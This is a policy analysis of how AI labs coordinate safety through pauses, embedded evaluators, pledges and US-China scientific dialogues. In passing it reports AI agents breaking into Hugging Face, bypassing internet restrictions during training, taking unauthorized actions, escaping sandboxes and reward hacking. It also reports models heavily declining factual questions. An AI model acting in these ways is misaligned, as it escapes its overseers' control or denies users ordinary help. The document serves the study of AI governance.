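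Neither lab's models were clearly safer than the other's. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. Every model except o3 flattered users to some degree. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. The Claude models were good at following the right instructions but weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards.

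These results show that rivals can look for faults in each other's models and publish what they find, even during a commercial dispute. Wired's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* (2025) reported on 1 August that Anthropic had cut OpenAI off for breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic said it would keep access open for safety tests. The results are a poor basis for ranking the two companies, because each chose its own tests and knew its own models better.

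Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic worked with their lawyers on a legally binding version, according to *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, the Korean broadcaster SBS's summary of The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models and kept none of the other's data. It is unclear whether they completed the deal before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and both companies declined to comment. In September, Rai's *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (2026) described the talks as still under way.

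The deal would have excluded unreleased models, according to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*. That is a serious gap, because one of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in was an unreleased system with weakened safeguards, which Anthropic's testers would not have seen under the deal.

### Separate pauses and a joint petition

In early June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about who should be able to slow AI down. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a slowdown or temporary pause, and said its research institute would help build the systems needed for a credible one. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

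After the Hugging Face break-in, both companies slowed some of their own work. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on models it was preparing for deployment. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that Anthropic also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set security criteria before going back.

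Each lab paused after its own accidents and chose its own conditions for resuming. Anthropic disclosed its pause only at the end of August, several weeks after the incidents that led to it, so rivals had little chance to respond with restraint of their own. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote around that time that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer".

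Employees had already acted together in late July, when 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and more soon followed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

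Support was uneven across the labs. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count of 546 signatories at Anthropic (9.8 percent of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3 percent) and 199 at Google (1.9 percent). The percentages are rough because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn. Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing, but many senior people signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

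Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the labs' position a classic prisoner's dilemma. The signatories' account sounds more like a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others will. The signatories want the means to slow down together, and say competitive pressure keeps any company from doing so alone. This is encouraging for negotiators, but an employee who signs a petition risks far less than a company that delays a model.

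Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accused the signatories of playing down the danger. The mild wording helped gather names because signatories didn't have to agree that it was time to slow down. It also meant that the companies did not commit to any action by endorsing the statement. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed but wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

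### Amodei's plan and the answers to it

In his September essay, Amodei proposed a way of getting from one company's promises to coordination with China:

1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators lasting access, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thought that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
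3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The steps did not have to come strictly in that order. But a rival gets little assurance from a limit on speed that it cannot check, which is why Amodei called evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pacing.

Altman agreed the same day and promised evaluators the same access. A day later he added that OpenAI could start work without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and soon suggested that rival labs review one another's models before release. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Hassabis also supported a slower pace. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, backed independent auditors but did not want a handful of companies to control frontier AI.

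Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was less enthusiastic. He implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Evidently, a company can delay its own model without seeing a need for a joint slowdown with its rivals.

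Of these answers, only Altman's contained a specific commitment. The plan's second step also needed help from the US government, but President Trump did not want a slowdown. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump replied, "whoever wins AI wins".

However, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The companies may have exchanged useful information in private. But on 30 November, OpenAI complained that it was still making important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs worked to comparable standards, so another two and a half months of contact with its closest competitors had not given it that assurance.

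The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the widest membership of these efforts. Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, including the company whose chief executive doubted the need for a slowdown and the one missing from the staff petition. The companies accepted internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Although the companies signed it jointly, its reported terms concern how each company supervises itself and don't require any of them to slow down.

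Anthropic kept its promise about evaluators, at least in part, within about a month. In October it gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data or model architecture. Before that, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, praises the commitment but concludes that the labs have fallen short of the employee-like access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

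### The autumn delays

OpenAI stopped work again in September, pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent bypassed restrictions on internet access during training, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

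On 30 November, Amodei announced another delay at Anthropic, this time not prompted by an accident. The company had put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. Before starting, Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company also held back the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

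The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", given that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up about half of it. The actual loss is probably smaller, because smaller-scale research continued and will recover some of the time. Anthropic said it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied in January.

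Outsiders cannot check the length of the delay because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training begins. The same article gives some evidence that the delay is real. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had put off pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there would have carried legal risk. But while postponing a future model, Anthropic still released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, shortly before its shares began trading.

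Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how far AI capabilities should exceed those of people and requiring every lab to demonstrate safeguards before passing successive thresholds. They did not announce a matching delay. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, they committed OpenAI to publishing a sensitive measure of its models' progress, which Amodei welcomed as a step towards a common measure.

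By then the two companies had almost exchanged positions. In June OpenAI had wanted governments to set the rules, but it now emphasised standards that labs would agree among themselves. Anthropic had offered in June to help build the means for a slowdown, and now wanted Congress to require risk assessments, audits and evaluators and to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Diario TI notes that Altman and Brockman did not specify who would check that labs complied or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Amodei's plan could settle both points, but only if Congress passed a law.

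### Why promises weaken under competition

When a company expects to be well ahead, or thinks the dangerous moment is years away, it can easily promise to stop. The promise becomes harder to keep when rivals catch up. In the worked example at D = 100, a lab whose rival goes fast does worse by staying careful, so it would also do worse by keeping a one-sided promise.

Anthropic faced this problem with the main promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models. In the 2023 version, the company promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its safeguards. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy so that it would still delay a dangerous model, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" (quoted from Axios in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*).

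The exception releases Anthropic from its promise when a race is most dangerous. Like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, Anthropic could take less care as its lead narrowed. If two labs adopted the exception and were level, neither would have to pause, however dangerous their models were. Amodei thinks that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have a lead that it considers significant.

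After the change, a rival that wants to know whether Anthropic will be careful next year must guess how large Anthropic will think its lead is. The change still has a reasonable defence. If Anthropic stopped alone and a less careful lab replaced it at the front, the world might be no safer. Anthropic's promise is also worth more if it is narrow enough for Anthropic to keep. And Anthropic has paused or delayed work twice since February without relying on the old pledge.

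The Next Web counts the rewritten pledge as one of several reversals in the first half of 2026. Anthropic withheld its most powerful model from the public, called for a coordinated slowdown and then released the model anyway. Amodei later estimated that holding back Mythos from February to June had lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay was therefore a real sacrifice, but it ended without any agreement among rivals. Tech Trenches scorns the slowdown Anthropic offered in June, which depended on every rival slowing down too. A company never has to keep such a promise as long as one competitor refuses.

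OpenAI's record is similar. In 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. The team never received it, and OpenAI disbanded the team within a year, according to Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024). In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. One careless competitor could still give OpenAI a reason to lower its standards, much as a competitor that catches up can release Anthropic from its promise to delay.

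### Whether a good example pulls rivals upward

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies that competition can also improve safety, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". A lab that adopts a responsible practice attracts researchers and customers, and its competitors copy the practice to avoid losing them. As evidence, he writes that when candidates join Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. "Almost without fail", those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so.

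This is plausible, because a few hundred scarce researchers can matter a lot to a lab. But Amodei gives no numbers and names no company that changed its conduct, and he has a stake in the conclusion. thezvi suspects some candidates mention whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. A company can also become interested in a practice without adopting it.

The public record offers better evidence. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with the *Preparedness Framework* that December, and Google DeepMind published a similar framework in May 2024. When Amodei promised to embed evaluators, Altman matched the promise the same day. Less than three weeks later, six companies had agreed to independent evaluations in the White House Accord, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. There were other pressures,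 including the summer's accidents, but the speed of Altman's response is hard to explain without Anthropic's example.

Rivals have so far copied frameworks, audits and access for outsiders. These cost money and require a lab to give up some secrecy, but it can adopt them without falling behind. Rivals have copied delays much less readily. OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down after their own systems had misbehaved, so it is hard to say that either followed the other. Anthropic's November delay is a better test of whether rivals copy delays because it followed no incident, but a few days is too little time to expect a rival to respond.

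Google's Hassabis supported a slower pace in September, but the company, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, had not announced a pause after an accident. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google claimed that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick, who works at Google, had said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Freedom Bunker is a partisan site, but if its dates are right, Google gave no public sign of holding back while its two main American rivals delayed models.

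That schedule does not prove that Google was racing. Google had not promised to delay releases, and it may have trained all four models before Amodei published his first essay. Anthropic also released new models that autumn. Whether Google has slowed down depends on when it starts its next large training run and how much AI research it hands over to Gemini in the meantime, and its competitors cannot observe either.

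## Reaching Chinese developers through scientists and unofficial meetings

No industry body brings American and Chinese frontier developers together, and Anthropic refuses even to sell to Chinese-owned companies. An American lab that wants to know how Zhipu or DeepSeek tests its models will probably have to start with scientists who know people on both sides. Diplomats call talks between officials Track 1, unofficial talks between experts or companies Track 2, and talks that mix the two Track 1.5.

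Since 2023, Track 2 meetings on AI safety have produced five joint statements by scientists and two international research agendas. A few senior people from Chinese labs have put their names to them. But the meetings have not led to a public agreement between an American developer and a Chinese one.

### Five statements by scientists

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from AI labs, runs the meetings. IDAIS gives details of the first four meetings, and Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reprints the statement from the fifth.

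| Place | Date | Participants included | Main agreed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang | "Coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance is critical" |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Bengio, Yao, Geoffrey Hinton, Xue Lan | "Humanity again needs to coordinate to avert a catastrophe" |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang | The world must "recognize AI safety as a global public good" |
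| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Hinton, Yao, Russell, Zhou Bowen | Some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts" |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang | States should "recognise the common threat" of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates the first meeting to 18–20 October. IDAIS gives 31 October, which is probably when the organisers published the statement.

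At Ditchley, the scientists asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing, they proposed red lines against building systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that earlier statements had treated most of the danger as a future problem, while the Shanghai signatories said some existing systems were already undermining human control.

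The London statement focused first on misuse, and mentioned loss of control mainly as one of the risks to prepare for next. Its signatories expected that within a year, people with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states. They wanted governments and developers to set thresholds at which a model would need testing and a delayed release, and to write these into a legal compact because they thought voluntary promises would not be enough.

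On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, and IDAIS reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The scientists met officials and technology executives again after the Shanghai meeting. IDAIS does not name the officials or executives at either meeting, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone who decides on training runs attended.

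Some of the signatories came from AI companies. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, signed in Beijing. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed the same text in Venice. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* also lists Bowman in Shanghai, along with Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun.

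### Meetings that reached the companies

Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met experts from Tsinghua University and other state-backed Chinese institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023, according to the Financial Times, which revealed the meetings the following January. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, arranged the talks, and a negotiator told the newspaper that the American, British and Chinese governments knew about them. The participants discussed technical cooperation and policy proposals for that year's UN and British meetings on AI. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, so the American developers heard from people who could explain Chinese thinking but did not run a Chinese lab.

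Singapore has done better at attracting companies. Its government held scientific meetings on AI safety in April 2025 and May 2026, and each produced a "Singapore Consensus" on what researchers should study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. The steering committee included Chinese scientists and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, the American labs' industry body.

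The contributors agreed, for example, on the need for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and for safeguards that survive in open-weight models. A companion report draws on developers' own practice to set out ten principles for managing AI agents, including that people must be able to interrupt them. Companies can easily agree to a shared research agenda because, as Casper and Mindermann write, it serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". The agenda also commits them to very little, since the contributors took part as individuals and the document is explicitly not a policy. According to the document, existing methods could have prevented many recent accidents, which suggests that labs need both more research and stronger reasons to use what they already know.

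The World AI Conference, held every July in Shanghai, brings more Chinese decision-makers together. In 2025 it devoted one of its main sessions to safety for the first time. On that trip, Hinton met a vice minister of science and Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group. Xi Jinping attended in person for the first time in 2026, according to *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026). A specialist in DigiChina's *Forum* noted that his speech contained his first known reference to loss of control specifically in connection with AI, but she doubted that he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it.

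Private meetings take place alongside the conference. One in 2025 covered early warning and crisis coordination, under a rule that let participants use what they heard but not reveal who said it. At another, on 18 July 2026, more than 70 people from universities, companies, think tanks and embassies met to discuss testing and standards, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

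In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders convened a public discussion on 29 April 2026. Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi joined by video, and the American academics Max Tegmark and David Krueger attended in person, according to Wong. No developer took part, but the panel let an American audience hear Chinese scientists describe the danger themselves. Two weeks later Trump said he and Xi had talked about working together on guardrails for AI, though nothing suggests that the panel caused this.

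Engineers could also meet through open-source projects. In October 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation, an open-source body under the Linux Foundation, announced new projects, including one from OpenAI and one from Alibaba. Global Times reports that Alibaba's project, OpenSandbox, provides isolated environments for running agents. Models from both countries have escaped from such environments, so a public project to build better ones would be a natural place for their engineers to meet.

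### The Chinese institutions that can make introductions

An outsider looking for a way in has several choices:

- Tsinghua University has the widest connections. Yao and Xue both lead institutes there, and Tang Jie is a professor there as well as Zhipu's chief scientist.
- Concordia AI hosts a safety forum at the Shanghai conference and has written risk frameworks with both Zhipu and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its founder, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement and helped steer the Singapore Consensus.
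- Shanghai AI Laboratory can discuss test results in detail because it builds and tests large models itself. Its director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs an official group on AI safety standards, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026).
- The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other governments. It is a network, launched in February 2025, of universities, think tanks and research institutes. A Chinese official has confirmed that it has government support, but Tsinghua names no commercial developer among its founders.
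- The AI Industry Alliance is closer to the companies. It works with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, and collects companies' written safety pledges, which now include a promise to take part in international dialogues. Two of its officers signed the Shanghai statement.

None of these can give orders to a developer. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, found little public evidence that even Shanghai AI Laboratory has legal authority to demand access to unreleased models from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu. The laboratory also develops its own models, so a company might not want to show it everything.

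Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance are the easiest of the large commercial developers to reach. Zhipu's leaders signed two of the scientists' statements, ByteDance has sent people to both IDAIS and Singapore, and Alibaba contributed in Singapore. Moonshot and MiniMax do not appear on the published lists of contributors to the 2026 Singapore Consensus or of signatories to the first four IDAIS statements.

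DeepSeek is missing from them too, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls it "conspicuously absent" from the second round of Chinese safety pledges. Its absence matters because Liang Wenfeng owns most of the company and could change its practice faster than a board of outside investors. But he may not be free to meet foreigners. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and that Liang had turned down an invitation to that February's AI summit in Paris.

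DeepSeek does work on safety, despite its absence. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's work on reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. It also covered new curbs on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi. A researcher at an American lab could start by asking DeepSeek's staff a technical question about this kind of work, which they could answer without endorsing any particular view of extinction risk.

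### Arranging a useful meeting

Academics are easier to bring together than company staff, and they can sign a statement without asking a company's lawyers. Chinese academics who attend often advise officials. But academics cannot postpone a training run. Company researchers know how their models fail and may be able to change a test within days of a meeting, although few can commit their employer to anything larger. A reasonable compromise is for a university to host the meeting and invite the people who run safety testing at each lab. The organiser could ask each company in advance which executive will hear the results. If a company cannot name one, the meeting probably won't affect its plans.

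Even executives can be poor guides to what their government will do. At the 2026 Shanghai conference, the heads of Chinese labs told Alvin Graylin they felt no official pressure to stop publishing weights. That same month, the press reported that Beijing might restrict exports of advanced models, and by late October Concordia AI was explaining China's new AI export controls to its readers. Concordia did not expect the controls to end open weights, so the executives were not entirely wrong, but an American lab that relied only on their word would have missed an important change.

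Engineers are more likely to describe a failed safeguard in a private meeting if a rival's marketing department won't hear about it. But secret talks look worse when they leak, as the Geneva meetings did after a few months, and outsiders can't check whether anyone followed up on them. A public statement gives a Chinese executive something to cite at home, but the signatories have to settle for wording they can all defend at home. Dong Ting of Tsinghua complains that experts identify shared risks at "conference after conference" while their apparent agreement hides a deeper problem (Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*). IDAIS combines private discussion with a published text. It could add a report a year later on which recommendations each signatory's institution had carried out. This would embarrass some signatories and make the next text more cautious, but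 also more reliable.

In 2026, misuse is easier to raise first than loss of control. Graylin found that Chinese labs mostly treat safety as compliance with rules, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. He expected proposals about cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons to do better. The London statement also puts misuse before loss of control. Organisers can still raise loss of control, because Chinese officials have begun to discuss it. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged it as a risk. Paul Triolo, who attended the Shanghai conference in both 2025 and 2026, thought Chinese views on safety had matured a great deal in between. A meeting could begin with cyberattacks and spend its second day on agents that escape from tests, since both subjects call for many of the same specialists.

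Technical talks carry a risk because explaining how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to explaining how to build it. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) suggests weighing how much a technique would improve safety against how much it would improve capability. A technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, but a lab's lawyers and researchers can still use the comparison before a meeting to debate what to share. If they cannot agree, the participants can discuss their general approach to testing and leave out the details.

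Meetings in China reach the most senior Chinese people. IDAIS reports that its scientists met senior Chinese officials and company executives at both of its Chinese meetings, and mentions no such sessions in Oxford or Venice. But Americans who travel to China have to worry about the security of their laptops and how the trip will look in Washington. If the meeting is in the United States, Chinese researchers may not get permission to come. Video solves the travel problem but makes a candid conversation less likely. Singapore is a good compromise for researchers, as the list of companies there shows, although a neutral city does not by itself bring anyone with the power to decide.

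Political risk at home is harder to avoid. In October 2026, a US government notice told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, and American security agencies had already accused several Chinese labs of large-scale copying. An American researcher who met DeepSeek in private might struggle to explain why. A Chinese executive who endorsed an American call for a slowdown would be siding with what Global Times called a "Cold War playbook". Both would be safer if a university invited them and the agenda covered only testing and accidents.

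The agenda should also leave out chips. At the Shanghai conference, the Chinese side most often asked for companies to be removed from US sanctions and export-control lists. Several people argued that Chinese labs with too little compute would cut corners on safety. They may be right, but American researchers have no power to grant such requests, and a meeting about them would soon become a futile trade negotiation. Sheehan would want even official negotiators to walk away if China wanted only to trade safety measures for looser export controls, because he thinks a government that treats safety as a concession will implement it badly.

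### Whether dialogue changes what labs do

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues that the most important decisions on AI safety will be made "within the two countries, not between them". He expects each government to act on its own view of its national interest, whatever the other does. He calls this "AI safety in parallel", and sees a modest role for dialogue in helping each side make its own systems safer and showing each side how seriously the other takes the problem. Without such information, leaders tend to assume their rival is taking no precautions.

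The second purpose doesn't depend on trust. A lab that claims to test for deception may be lying, but its engineers will struggle to discuss the difficulties of such tests for two hours if they have never run one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an American lab thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a Chinese rival tests seriously. If a lab that tests seriously would give a convincing account 90 percent of the time, and one that doesn't would do so 20 percent of the time, then by Bayes' rule a convincing account raises the estimate to 66 percent. But a lab can understand a danger fully and still hurry. A good discussion does not guarantee action, as Sheehan himself says, but it gives a rival more evidence than a signature does.

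The best evidence for a larger effect comes from Zhipu. Its chief executive signed the Beijing red lines in 2024, its chief scientist signed a statement in Venice that September, and Concordia AI helped write its framework for open-weight models. In April 2026 the London signatories asked developers to delay releasing models with dangerous cyber abilities, especially open-weight ones. Four months later Zhipu delayed the release of such a model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks. The meetings may have influenced Zhipu, but companies that already care about safety are more likely to attend them, and Zhipu attributed the delay to the model's abilities.

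Dialogue may also have influenced what Chinese laboratories test for. In July 2024, four months after the Beijing meeting, Zhou Bowen proposed warning lines and red lines for AI. A year later, Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests of 18 models covered most of the dangers on the Beijing list. Western developers had already published similar lists, so the laboratory could have found the idea elsewhere. Zhou has since brought the subject into China's own rule-making, calling for work on frontier risks and for countries to recognise one another's test results at the first meeting of his standards group in March 2026. This fits Sheehan's argument well, because a scientist who attends international dialogues can carry an idea into the domestic process that will decide whether labs have to follow it.

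The scientists have had less success when asking developers for large sacrifices. OpenAI never gave one safety team even the fifth of its secured computing power that it had promised. The Beijing signatories wanted no system to be able to improve itself autonomously, but leading developers are now openly trying to automate AI research.

Supporters of these dialogues often compare them to the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. In 1962, American and Soviet participants proposed sealed seismic stations that could help detect underground nuclear tests with fewer foreign inspectors. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in his letters to President Kennedy. The two governments still could not agree on inspections, and their 1963 treaty banned tests everywhere except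 underground.

American scientists also spent much of the 1960s telling Soviet colleagues that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. The Soviet premier rejected this argument when the American government made it in 1967, but in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defences. The scientists probably contributed to this change, but it is hard to say how much, since American officials were making the same case and the defences were expensive and unreliable.

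Pugwash therefore supports the limited claim that scientists can work out technical ideas before governments are ready to use them. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong draws a similar lesson from Cold War arms control, which relied on seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections without waiting for the two sides to trust each other. Scientists from American and Chinese labs could now do comparable work on shared tests or a common way of describing accidents.

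Pugwash differs from the AI case in other ways. Governments owned the nuclear weapons, so a scientist who persuaded a minister had reached someone with authority over them. At least a dozen companies and institutes now build frontier models, and persuading the Chinese government would not by itself change what Google does. Many AI researchers also own part of the company whose work they would be slowing, whereas the Pugwash scientists owned no shares in a bomb manufacturer. Pugwash also had more time. The test ban came six years after the first conference and the missile treaty 15 years after it, while Amodei thinks dangerous swarms of agents could arrive within a year.

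Chinese scientists attended the early Pugwash conferences, stopped coming in the early 1960s as China's relations with Moscow broke down, and stayed away until the mid-1980s. The present dialogues also depend on Beijing's permission and could likewise be interrupted. Their organisers would be wise to leave each meeting with something both sides can keep using if the next one never happens, such as a test that every lab can run on its own.

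## Using talks between the two governments

An American lab and a Chinese lab can't make a binding deal with each other, even if their engineers trust each other. If DeepSeek promised Anthropic that it would delay a model and then released it anyway, an American court could do little to a company whose staff and offices are in China, and a Chinese court would be unlikely to punish DeepSeek on Anthropic's behalf. Shared secrets are just as hard to protect, because neither lab can promise that its own government will never demand to see them.

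Governments can require developers on their territory to report accidents, admit inspectors or stop training. They can also tell each other whether a cyberattack was deliberate, which a company cannot do with any authority. American and Chinese officials have discussed AI on and off since 2024, but they have agreed on very little that would bind developers.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in 2023 that their officials should discuss AI, and the officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao of the Chinese foreign ministry chaired the meeting with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council. The Chinese side argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI and objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth,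 professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). The Chinese account includes an exchange of views but no new commitment.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a "mismatch" because the US sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator were also represented, so the mismatch may have been smaller than this suggests. But a lab hoping for an exchange about testing would want to know whom those ministries sent.

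At a summit in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published this point, so it is better established than most of what followed. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* calls it the first such step between the two countries, but says it was unclear whether further talks would follow.

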